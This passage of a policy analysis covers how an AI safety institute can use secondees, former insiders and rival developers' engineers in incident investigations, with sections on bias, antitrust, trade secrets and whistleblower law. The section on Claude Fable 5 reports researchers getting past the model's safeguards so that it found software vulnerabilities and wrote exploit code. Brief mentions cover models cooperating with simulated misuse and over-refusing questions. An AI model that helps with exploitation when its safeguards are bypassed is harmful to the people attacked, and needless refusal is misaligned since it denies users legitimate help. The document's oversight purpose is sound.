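Research on capture in AI policy relies much more on interviews and argument than on data about decisions. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about corporate influence on US policy for general-purpose AI. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which issues the government considers. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academics and nine the management of information. Seven mentioned cultural capture through status. These numbers measure what the experts worried about, which may differ from how often each kind of influence occurs.

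Agenda-setting is easy to overlook during an incident because it can look like ordinary help. If A's engineers write the first list of possible causes, they influence every test that follows.

More recent work raises a similar worry about where governments get their knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, examines government complicity as well as industry interference. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, von Knebel accepts that secondments can build government expertise but raises concerns about the revolving door. Nobody seems to have measured whether borrowed engineers change an AI institute's findings, and the institutes may be too small and too new for such a study.

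### The engineer who vouched for Horizon

British courts have already relied on a supplier's engineer to explain a faulty computer system, with terrible results. When Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu ran for the Post Office, showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often blamed the self-employed sub-postmaster who ran the branch. About 1,000 people were prosecuted, and only 50 to 60 of them avoided conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

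Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had helped build Horizon, gave evidence for the prosecution. The Law Gazette describes his evidence as crucial to at least a dozen cases. One was the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, who went to prison for theft while pregnant. Her defence expert, Charles McLachlan, set out his instructions, the documents he had received and his overriding duty to the court, but Jenkins commented on McLachlan's findings in an ordinary witness statement, according to Post Office Scandal's *Gareth Jenkins*. The public inquiry's counsel asked Jenkins why none of his statements in the case had mentioned bugs in Horizon, and he answered that he had not thought he needed to.

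Jenkins knew about bugs in Horizon. About two weeks before Misra's trial, he wrote an internal note on one that caused errors in some branch accounts. It affected a newer version of Horizon than the one behind the charges against her, so people disagree about how relevant it was to her case. In a statement for later prosecutions, he wrote that he fully believed Horizon recorded data accurately.

In 2019, sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates proved in the High Court that Horizon could cause the unexplained errors for which the Post Office had held them responsible. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021. A barrister had advised the Post Office in 2013 that its witness, Jenkins, had failed in his duties as an expert, and it stopped using him.

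What Jenkins understood at the time is disputed. He told the inquiry that he had acted honestly. BBC's *What we learned from IT expert at Post Office inquiry* reports that he still challenged some of the High Court's findings and thought Fujitsu had fixed bugs quickly. According to the BBC's live coverage, he also said he learned only in 2020 why the Post Office had dropped him. The inquiry saw a letter to him that described an expert's duties, but he said he did not remember it. Post Office Scandal's *Gareth Jenkins Day 2* says that he had seen himself as part of the prosecution team and thought it obvious that he was biased because he worked for Fujitsu. The Post Office had never explained to him in person what an expert witness must do.

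The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, found that Fujitsu employees knew Horizon had bugs and that Post Office officials should have known. But the volume is mainly about the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation, so it does not settle how far Jenkins was to blame. The inquiry cannot decide whether anyone committed a crime. Police were investigating more than 45 people in mid-2025, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*. Their investigation was still running in May 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses as it sits on Post Office scandal*.

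Jenkins worked for Fujitsu, so he had a financial tie too. But he described being on the prosecution's side, and in experiments by Moore and colleagues, taking a side was enough to bias people. He had also worked on the system he was defending, which could have led to motivated reasoning. His own evidence cannot show which of these, if any, affected him.

The case shows a risk in treating the secondee as a witness, which is otherwise the safest way to use her. The institute should tell her in writing that she is there to help find the truth, even if it hurts A, and that she must disclose known faults without being asked. It also needs the records that would let someone else contradict her. Charles Cipione, an expert for the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), later analysed about 57,000 records of faults and support requests, far more than defendants in the earlier trials had access to.

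### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

Before the secondee speaks to the team, each investigator should spend half an hour writing down the possible causes and what evidence would count against each. There is good evidence that hearing a conclusion first can change an expert's judgement. In a small study from 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that they had judged to be a match years earlier. This time, the examiners heard that the prints came from a notorious false match by the FBI, and four of the five changed their answer.

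Writing things down in advance also makes it harder to choose a convenient test afterwards. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of 30 large, publicly funded American heart trials published before 2000 found a benefit from the treatment. Only 2 of 25 later trials did, after researchers had to register their main measure of success beforehand. Other things changed in those years, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

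Whoever repeats the most important tests should not know the first result. In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. Colleagues checked the match and agreed, but they already knew the first examiner's conclusion. In an AI incident, a second engineer could receive the two versions of the model under neutral names, run the same prompts and report the failure rates before seeing anyone else's.

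The institute can also pair experts with opposed ties, such as someone who worked for A and someone who has publicly criticised it. In both of Moore and colleagues' experiments with buyers and sellers, the two sides' estimates were far apart, but the midpoint was within $300,000 of the professors' figure. This worked because the two biases were of similar size and both sides had the same information. If the person from A knows much more, the critic cannot offset her bias. Averaging their answers also makes no sense when they name different causes and only one is real. A list of facts on which both experts agree is more useful than a midpoint.

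A second expert can also make the first one careless. Sah and Loewenstein (2015) found that advisers with a conflict of interest could give more biased advice when they knew a second opinion was available. Each expert should therefore write and sign a separate account, so that neither can rely on the other to correct their mistakes.

Finally, anyone on the team should be able to record a dissent in the report in their own words, though the evidence for this is weaker. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who really disagreed prompted more original thinking in a group than people told to play devil's advocate. But others can ignore a dissent. Kwak points out that the economist Raghuram Rajan warned the Federal Reserve's main conference in 2005 that changes in finance were making the system less stable. Senior economists criticised him, and the Federal Reserve did not change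 its policy. The head of the investigation should therefore have to answer each dissent in writing, and say which test would settle it, before the report reaches ministers.

Experts can also question their own theories. Kwak cites research in which people role-playing opposing sides in a lawsuit had to list the weaknesses in their own case, which removed their bias towards it. The institute could ask the secondee to list the weaknesses in her theory about the data filter.

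None of this helps much if everyone on the team shares the same wrong assumption. To catch such an assumption, the institute needs people who know the setting where the harm happened. The hospital's IT manager may know little about training models, but could notice that the failures began on the day the office program was updated.

### Signs that bias is affecting the investigation

The deputy head could look for these warning signs every evening:

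- The team has dropped a possible cause, and nobody can point to the test that ruled it out.
- Every cause on the list came from people who work for A or used to.
- The team asks one person to settle every technical argument.
- Tests that point to A face more checks than tests that clear it.
- The draft has become milder after a call with A, although there is no new evidence.
- Staff have started to use A's name for the failure, such as "unexpected behaviour", where victims would call it an attack.

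A single sign may have an innocent explanation. For example, the team may drop a cause because it is physically impossible, or A may correct a real mistake in the draft. The deputy head should still ask for the reason and write it down. If the team hasn't tested a cause, it should either test it or list it in the report as untested.

### Former insiders as critics

People who leave a developer are often its sharpest critics. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, is one example. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Such critics know which records to ask for and which reassurances to doubt. An institute would lose their help if it treated every former employee as loyal to the company.

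But the public mostly hears from the former employees who speak out, and they may not be typical. Many others leave quietly, stay friends with their old team and might like to return. The institute can't tell from the alumna's employment history which kind of former employee she is.

A critic can also be biased against the company. Someone who has argued for a year that A's models deceive people has taken a side, much like the advisers in the experiments, and could too readily mistake an ordinary software bug for deception. She may also share her former colleagues' technical assumptions, even if she thinks their managers are reckless. She should propose causes and look for flaws in A's account, but other people should test whether she is right.

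## Using a rival developer's staff

An engineer from rival Developer B has no former team or training run at Developer A to defend. They also work every day on models much like A's, so their skills are current and they may recognise a fault they have seen before. But B has its own interests in what the engineer concludes, and those interests do not all favour the same conclusion.

### Three opposed incentives

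If the investigation finds that A's model is dangerous, some of A's customers may move to B. That gives B's employee, who owns $800,000 of B's shares, a reason to exaggerate the failure.

But the fault may come from a training method that B also uses. A harsh finding about A could then lead ministers to restrict B's model too, so B's employee would have a reason to call the fault minor or to blame something that only A does.

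B also has to consider its own next failure, when the government might borrow engineers from A. Those engineers would remember how B had treated them, so B might keep its criticism mild even if its own model were safe.

An official cannot tell which incentive is strongest, because that depends on things B knows and the institute does not, such as whether B's model has the same weakness. There is also little direct evidence of how rivals behave in an emergency. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models on many tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Both companies reported strengths as well as faults, but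 neither was in a crisis, and each knew that the other was about to publish.

Rivals also argue about fairness even when a finding is correct. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in many companies' software, normally gave each company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release its fix, and Microsoft complained that Google was trying to catch it out. Google could answer that it applied the same deadline to everyone, which is easier to defend than a deadline set for one competitor.

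### Amazon's report on Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic after a warning from Amazon, which was Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners because of its hacking skills. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Fable then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

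*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking skills of every developer's leading models. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account of the calls to two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called officials.

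On 12 June officials pressed Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department sent an export-control order that barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening.

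Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the weakness was narrow. It said it had reviewed a demonstration and found only minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence and argued that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models.

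The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*). In a letter, he noted that Anthropic had agreed to work on standards for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Anthropic had also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

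#### Amazon's three roles

Herrera and Nolan estimate that Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. *Investor and Informant*, by aicentral, gives a figure of more than $8 billion, which may leave out later deals. It also describes Amazon as Anthropic's main cloud supplier, with a $100 billion computing commitment from April 2026, and as a seller of competing models through its Bedrock service.

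Amazon's financial interests therefore conflicted with one another. It could gain if customers switched to other models on Bedrock, but it also made money by selling computing to Anthropic and reselling Anthropic's models. Its investment in Anthropic would also lose value if the controls did the company lasting damage. These ties make it hard to believe that Amazon invented a problem to hurt a rival, but they don't show that it judged the problem's seriousness correctly.

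#### What is confirmed

Much of the reporting on Amazon's contacts with the government relies on unnamed sources. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026) relied on one unnamed source for Jassy's role. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, could not establish whether officials had asked Amazon to test Fable.

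Officials may also have had other reasons to act. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that they worried about China, and Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency controls before Fable came out.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The government imposed the controls and later lifted them | Anthropic's statements and Lutnick's public post |
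| Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards | Anthropic confirmed it after reviewing the report |
| Jassy told Bessent about it | Unnamed sources |
| At least five other companies called officials | Axios, without naming the companies |
| The government asked Amazon for feedback on Fable | One unnamed source, whom Politico quoted |
| Anthropic's chief executive refused to fix or withdraw the model | White House adviser David Sacks, in a public post |
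| A Chinese-linked group had used the same weakness | Unnamed sources on the government's suspicion; Nolan relays that the evidence was unclear |

#### Did anyone independent check the finding?

The dispute over Amazon's report was about whether Fable's answers gave an attacker anything new, since nobody seriously disputed that Fable had produced them. Anthropic tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and reported that all eight could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. If the finding is right, it is strong evidence that the answers added nothing new, but Anthropic had an interest in the result because it wanted its model back on sale.

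Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She is an outside expert, but she reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown on Anthropic's*. Anthropic says that researchers at the US AI institute, then called CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It does not say that the researchers repeated the comparison with weaker models, which was the most important test.

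Politico reported that officials thought Amazon's findings were "proof" enough, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. They had some reason to hurry, because Anthropic itself had called Mythos-class hacking skills too dangerous for general release. But the institute could probably have sent the same requests to several other models within a day. A short restriction during that test would have been easier to defend than an order that was based on one conflicted company's report and drew a denial from another.

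Since then, Anthropic has begun drafting a common severity scale for such weaknesses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of its four criteria is how much more the weakness lets an attacker do than existing tools allow. It is sensible to apply that criterion to any rival's finding, but the companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would score.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

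The United States has had a more formal way to involve competitors. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021 to learn from serious cyberattacks. Its members included federal officials and people from companies such as Google, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks. Moussouris was one of the first members.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known investigation concerned hackers linked to China who broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service in 2023. They reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board's deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, which competes with Microsoft in email and cloud computing. She stayed out of the review, and Dmitri Alperovitch took her place as acting deputy chair. He ran a think tank, but he had co-founded CrowdStrike,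 a security company that also competes with Microsoft, and left it in 2020.

The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, but Microsoft cooperated and was among the 20 organisations and experts that provided information. The board also compared Microsoft's security with that of Google, Amazon and Oracle, so the rivals contributed knowledge of their own systems while the board made the judgement.

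The resulting report, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), concluded that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The hackers had used a signing key from 2016 to forge login credentials, and Microsoft still did not know how they had obtained it. Microsoft had also left an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for months. The review took almost eight months, which would be far too long for deciding whether to withdraw a model.

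Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for the failings at a House committee hearing in June 2024. But he thought it was a mistake to appoint people who worked for competitors of a company under review. Google had already used the report in May to promote its office software as a safer alternative to Microsoft's. Adkins' recusal could not prevent that, because anyone can quote a published report. Other critics, including witnesses at a Senate hearing in January 2024, wanted more independence from industry and clearer rules on recusal.

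The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, along with those of its other advisory committees. The board was then reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. The department had not named new members by late 2025, so an official who wants to use the board in an AI incident should first check whether it has any.

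### Why B should not see A's internal records

B's employee might find the fault sooner if they could see A's training records. They would also learn how A filters its data, which experiments failed and perhaps when A's next model is due. They would take this knowledge back to B, even if they tried to forget it.

Competition law is one obstacle. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors can break it by exchanging sensitive information. British and EU law have similar bans. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors could be enough for illegal coordination. Prices, costs and launch dates are the riskiest subjects to discuss. If developer A told developer B that its repair would take six weeks, B could bring forward a launch or stop offering discounts.

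Sharing technical information about a security flaw carries much less antitrust risk. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission advised in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added an antitrust exemption for companies, but it lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and Congress at first revived it for only a few months. Even when in force, the exemption might not cover a failure unrelated to cybersecurity, such as dangerous medical advice.

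An official's presence does not make an exchange legal. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that government employees' knowledge or tacit approval of companies' conduct did not exempt it from the Sherman Act. The institute's lawyers should therefore approve the agenda for any meeting that includes both A and B, and end the meeting if it moves on to business plans.

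Trade-secret law also gives a developer good reason to refuse to show its training methods to a rival, because a company that doesn't take reasonable steps to keep a secret may lose legal protection for it. Under section 1905 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that the government could also owe a company compensation if it promised to keep the company's data confidential and then disclosed the data or used it to assess a competitor's product.

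American courts have faced a similar problem in lawsuits between competitors. In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec Corp.* (1992), an appeals court upheld an order that kept one company's in-house lawyer from seeing the other's trade secrets. Even an honest lawyer could find it hard to advise his employer without using what he had read. The order let an independent consultant examine the material instead. An AI institute can similarly give A's records to its own staff or to an expert on retainer who doesn't work for a company in the market. Information barriers, which keep information from specified people, can help, but they cannot make B's employee forget what they have already learned.

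The institute may still want B's opinion on A's explanation. It can ask a general question, such as whether removing a data filter could cause this type of failure, as long as the question refers only to published methods. If the question would reveal a secret, the institute should ask someone else.

### How to use two rivals

With these limits, a rival's engineers mostly do work that the institute's own testers could do. The institute should therefore try its own staff and experts on retainer first. If it still needs people, or someone used to models of this size, it can bring in engineers from B and from C, another invented competitor. C should not own part of A or B. Google, for example, would be a poor choice to investigate Anthropic because it is a major shareholder in the company.

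1. The institute writes a set of prompts and decides what counts as a failure before either engineer starts.
2. Both engineers test the public version of A's model on the institute's computers, without seeing A's records.
3. They work separately, and neither learns the other's results until both have signed their own.
4. Institute staff repeat the decisive test on A's model, and then on B's and C's.
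5. The institute publishes the engineers' ties and tasks with the results.

The engineers can propose extra prompts, since finding weaknesses is one of their main skills. The institute should try those prompts on all three models and report the results separately.

Suppose everyone uses the same 200 prompts and gets these results:

| Test (invented) | Failures out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| B's engineer on A's model | 40 | 20% |
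| C's engineer on A's model | 22 | 11% |
| Institute staff on A's model | 24 | 12% |
| Institute staff on B's model | 21 | 10.5% |
| Institute staff on C's model | 3 | 1.5% |

B's engineer found almost twice as many failures as the others. Institute staff should read all 40 answers before they suspect bias. They might find that in 16 answers, the model began to help with a harmful request but stopped before giving anything useful. The engineer may honestly think those answers count as failures, but they do not meet the definition the institute set beforehand.

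The test of B's model matters more. That model failed almost as often as A's, and 200 prompts are too few to show that A's is worse. If ministers withdrew A's model on this evidence alone, many customers might move to one that was just as unsafe. Without the comparison, B's high figure for A's model would have made the problem look like A's alone.

Two rivals can still make the same mistake. If B and C both fear new regulation, both may describe a serious weakness as normal for the industry. They may also overlook the same cause. The institute should therefore not treat agreement between B and C as proof, and should include an academic or a non-profit tester when it can.

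### What B's employee could do

In the invented case, the institute would bring in B's employee as a contractor, since section 208 would probably bar them from taking part as a government employee. The employee could start with a day of testing, then spend an hour explaining which causes they would investigate.

The contract should forbid the borrowed staff to tell B what they learn, and B should agree in writing not to ask. B should also promise not to mention its help in advertising. B could still quote the institute's report once it was public, as Google did with the board's report, so the institute's report should include the test of B's own model.

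The institute could publish this with the results:

> **Statement of ties (invented)**
>
> An employee of Developer B, which competes with Developer A, tested the public version of A's model for one day. B paid their salary, and they own $800,000 in B shares. They used prompts written by the institute and saw none of A's internal records. An employee of Developer C ran the same test separately. Our findings rely on the results from institute staff, who repeated the test on all three companies' models. Neither employee helped judge the cause or advised ministers.

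B needs to know that its model failed 10.5% of the time in the test, but the engineer should not pass this on, because nobody could check what else they had said. The institute should instead write to B and C on the same day, give each only its own model's results, and ask both to report what they find when they look for the cause.

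## Keeping investigation information from the developer

The secondee from Developer A could learn far more than B's engineer, because she would work beside the people investigating her own employer. The institute would do better to leave her at A and question her as a witness. But suppose that in the invented case it has brought her in to find logs and explain what A changed.

She could then tell A what the investigators suspect, what ministers are planning and which of its staff have talked. If A knew that the institute suspected the data filter, it could prepare a defence on that point and neglect other causes. If it knew that ministers might withdraw the model, it could lobby them before they had read the findings. A witness whose name got back to A might lose her job or stop answering questions.

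Leaks to the accounting firm KPMG damaged the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work. Brian Sweet left the board for KPMG in 2015 and brought confidential lists of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. People still at the board passed on later lists, and KPMG staff used one to review the chosen audits again before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle a case over the leaks and cheating in its staff training exams.

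The government can also receive information that a developer wants to keep secret. The alumna knows how A trains its models and has signed a non-disclosure agreement promising not to reveal it. If she explains A's methods to the institute, A might sue her, and the institute would hold secrets that B would like to have.

### What officials must keep secret

US law protects A's secrets better than it protects the secrecy of an investigation into A. Section 1905 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or "style of work". An institute engineer convicted of telling B how A filters its data would also have to be fired.

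Prosecutors must prove that she knew a policy, regulation or law forbade the disclosure, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived US Department of Justice manual. The institute should therefore mark A's records as confidential and explain the rules on each expert's first day. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's page of federal prosecution data, *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, showed two under section 1905 in fiscal 2026.

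Section 1905 fits poorly if the secondee leaks the institute's own theories and plans to A, because these are not A's secrets. An ethics regulation, 5 CFR 2635.703, fits better. It bars employees from trading on non-public information or letting anyone use it improperly for private gain, including by "knowing unauthorized disclosure" (quoted in LegalFix's *Use of nonpublic information*). If the secondee warned A about a planned withdrawal, she would probably break this rule even if she gained nothing herself. She could lose her post, but breaking the rule is not in itself a crime.

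Both rules mainly bind people who still work for the government. Section 1905 also covers some private-sector staff after they leave, but only those an agency borrowed through the exchange programme for technology workers in chapter 37 of title 5. The institute should therefore have every surge expert sign a confidentiality agreement that still binds her after she leaves. US law requires such an agreement to state that she may still report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. In Britain, the Civil Service Code already requires people to maintain confidentiality after they leave.

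### Speaking for the company

Three more sections of title 18 restrict what the secondee may do on A's behalf.

| Section | When it applies | What it bars |
|---|---|---|
| 203 | During government service | Taking pay for representing A before the government, whoever does the representing |
| 205 | During government service | Acting as A's agent before the government, even unpaid |
| 207 | After government service | Contacting the government for A, to influence it, about a specific case she worked on |

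Sections 203 and 205 apply more narrowly to special government employees, but they still cover cases with specific parties in which the employee has taken a substantial part. The ban in section 207 lasts as long as the case does.

Section 207 would not stop the secondee from returning to A, or from telling her colleagues there how to answer the institute. It also has an exception for scientific or technological information provided under procedures the agency accepts. She could therefore explain A's repair to the institute if it had accepted the procedures for doing so.

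### The alumna's promise of silence

The alumna has some protection if she shares A's trade secrets with officials. Under section 1833(b) of title 18 (Justia, *Exceptions to prohibitions*), nobody is liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

These conditions leave gaps. A model can fail badly without anyone breaking the law, and then there may be no violation to report. The immunity covers only trade-secret law, so A might still sue her for breach of contract. A British official does not count as a federal, state or local one. PolicyRisk's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* points out that the immunity does not excuse illegal access, so it would not protect her if she logged in to A's systems with an old password.

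She is unlikely to face prosecution for stealing trade secrets, which carries up to ten years in prison. Under the US Code, prosecutors would have to show that she meant the secret to benefit someone other than A economically, and intended or knew that this would injure A. That would be hard to show if she told only the institute, and easier if she told B.

She should not have to rely on any of this. Before the first interview, the institute should ask A for a written release that lets her answer questions about the failing model and its earlier versions. A should also promise not to sue her or cancel her equity for answering.

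The release should cover equity because OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' equity at risk. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not cancel vested equity and released most former staff from the promise, but their ordinary duties of confidentiality remained.

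Kokotajlo also signed that year's open letter on the right to warn the public. Its 13 signatories complained that whistleblower laws protected reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was still legal.

### Whistleblower protections now in force

California has since closed part of that gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI. Under the state's Labor Code, a frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that stops certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general or a federal authority. The US AI institute should qualify as a federal authority because it belongs to a federal department.

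Employees need a way to report concerns outside the company because managers may ignore them. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. In a lawsuit under SB 53, however, an employee only has to show that their report contributed to how the developer treated them. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

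The protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Many serious failures would not qualify, because the Labor Code defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear which employees the law protects and notes that it does not protect contractors or outside evaluators. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators removed contractors while amending the bill. The law also does not mention former employees, so the alumna should not count on its protection.

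However, any employee can report a suspected breach of the law. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the secondee reasonably believed that A had missed the deadline, she could report this to officials regardless of her job.

EU law protects more people. Koivula and Koch, who work for AI policy and whistleblower organisations, write that the EU's whistleblowing directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 and protects contractors and former workers as well as employees. But the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) says protection from retaliation depends on having a contract under EU law, which would exclude most engineers in California. The AI Office also has an online reporting tool, but feedback can take three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's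 *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

Illinois has also passed whistleblower protections, which take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's frontier AI law has none. A federal bill that would cover former employees and contractors was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

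Congress could also weaken California's law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that one House bill would bar states from requiring developers to report incidents, although a sponsor's revision would let more protective state laws stand.

### Six controls

The institute should set up these controls in order, starting before the secondee arrives.

| Control | What it stops | What it cannot stop |
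|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate accounts and devices | Files copying themselves to A's systems, and A's administrators reading her messages | A photograph of the screen |
| 2. Access by task | Her seeing theories, witness names or plans that she does not need | Her guessing a theory from the questions |
| 3. One recorded channel to A | Conflicting requests, and later disputes over who told A what | Messages outside the channel |
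| 4. No informal chats with former colleagues | Casual hints and friendly questions | A private conversation that nobody reports |
| 5. Exit interview | Forgotten files and log-ins, and confusion about what stays secret | Deliberate concealment |
| 6. Cooling-off period | Immediate use of what she learned in A's defence | Use of knowledge that is still valuable afterwards |

None of these controls can remove what she remembers, so the second is the most important because it limits what she learns. She needs A's logs and a list of questions, but not the team's drafts. If investigators ask her only about the data filter, she will know what they suspect. They should ask about every change between January and April, including those that do not interest them.

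For the recorded channel, the institute and A should each name two people and use one shared mailbox. A second person should take notes on every call. These records also protect officials. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report on a Commerce Department investigation into Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips. Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the Justice Department then took it over. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. A complete record of such contacts would make that claim easier to check.

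At the exit interview, the secondee should return her devices, list any contact with A outside the channel and review what she must still keep secret. The institute should close her accounts the same day.

The cooling-off period should depend on events as well as dates, because some secrets last longer than others. A planned withdrawal stops being secret when ministers announce it, but even after that, A could use the institute's test prompts to make its next model look safe. The secondee should stay out of A's legal defence and A's dealings with the institute until the final report is published. She should also stay out of any work on passing the institute's tests until the institute has replaced them. In Britain, her secondment agreement would have to set these limits.

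### One day of the secondee's messages

On her second day, the secondee drafts ten messages. A has already agreed that she may explain its systems to institute staff.

| Time | Message (invented) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 08:10 | Asks A's personnel office when her health insurance renews | Allowed |
| 08:40 | Tells an institute engineer where A keeps its training logs | Allowed |
| 09:30 | Asks A for logs that are missing from one week in March | Allowed through the recorded channel |
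| 10:15 | Tells a former teammate that the institute does not suspect the data filter | Forbidden |
| 11:20 | Sends A a prompt that makes its model help attackers | Allowed through the recorded channel, immediately |
| 13:05 | Tells A's lawyer which engineers the institute will interview | Forbidden |
| 14:30 | Asks the deputy head to give A two more days, because her manager at A wants them | Forbidden |
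| 15:45 | Explains to B's engineer how A filters its data | Forbidden |
| 17:10 | Advises her brother not to buy A's shares this week | Forbidden |
| 18:00 | Wishes a former teammate a happy birthday | Forbidden until she leaves |

If she denies one theory and says nothing about the next, her former colleagues can infer that the next one is right. This risk is easy to miss in the 10:15 message, which is tempting because it seems to reveal little. She should send every former colleague the same reply, that she cannot talk until the work is over, and forward the question to the deputy head.

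By requesting the extra time at 14:30, she would be acting for A, which could be a crime under section 205. A should make the request itself. The message to her brother would misuse non-public information under the ethics regulation, and securities law could also apply. The birthday message is harmless, but the reply might not be, and a simple rule is easier to follow for three weeks.

### Why a total barrier would stop urgent repairs

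The institute can find a dangerous fault in A's model, but only A can repair the model. If the institute told A nothing until the final report, attackers could go on using the fault for weeks.

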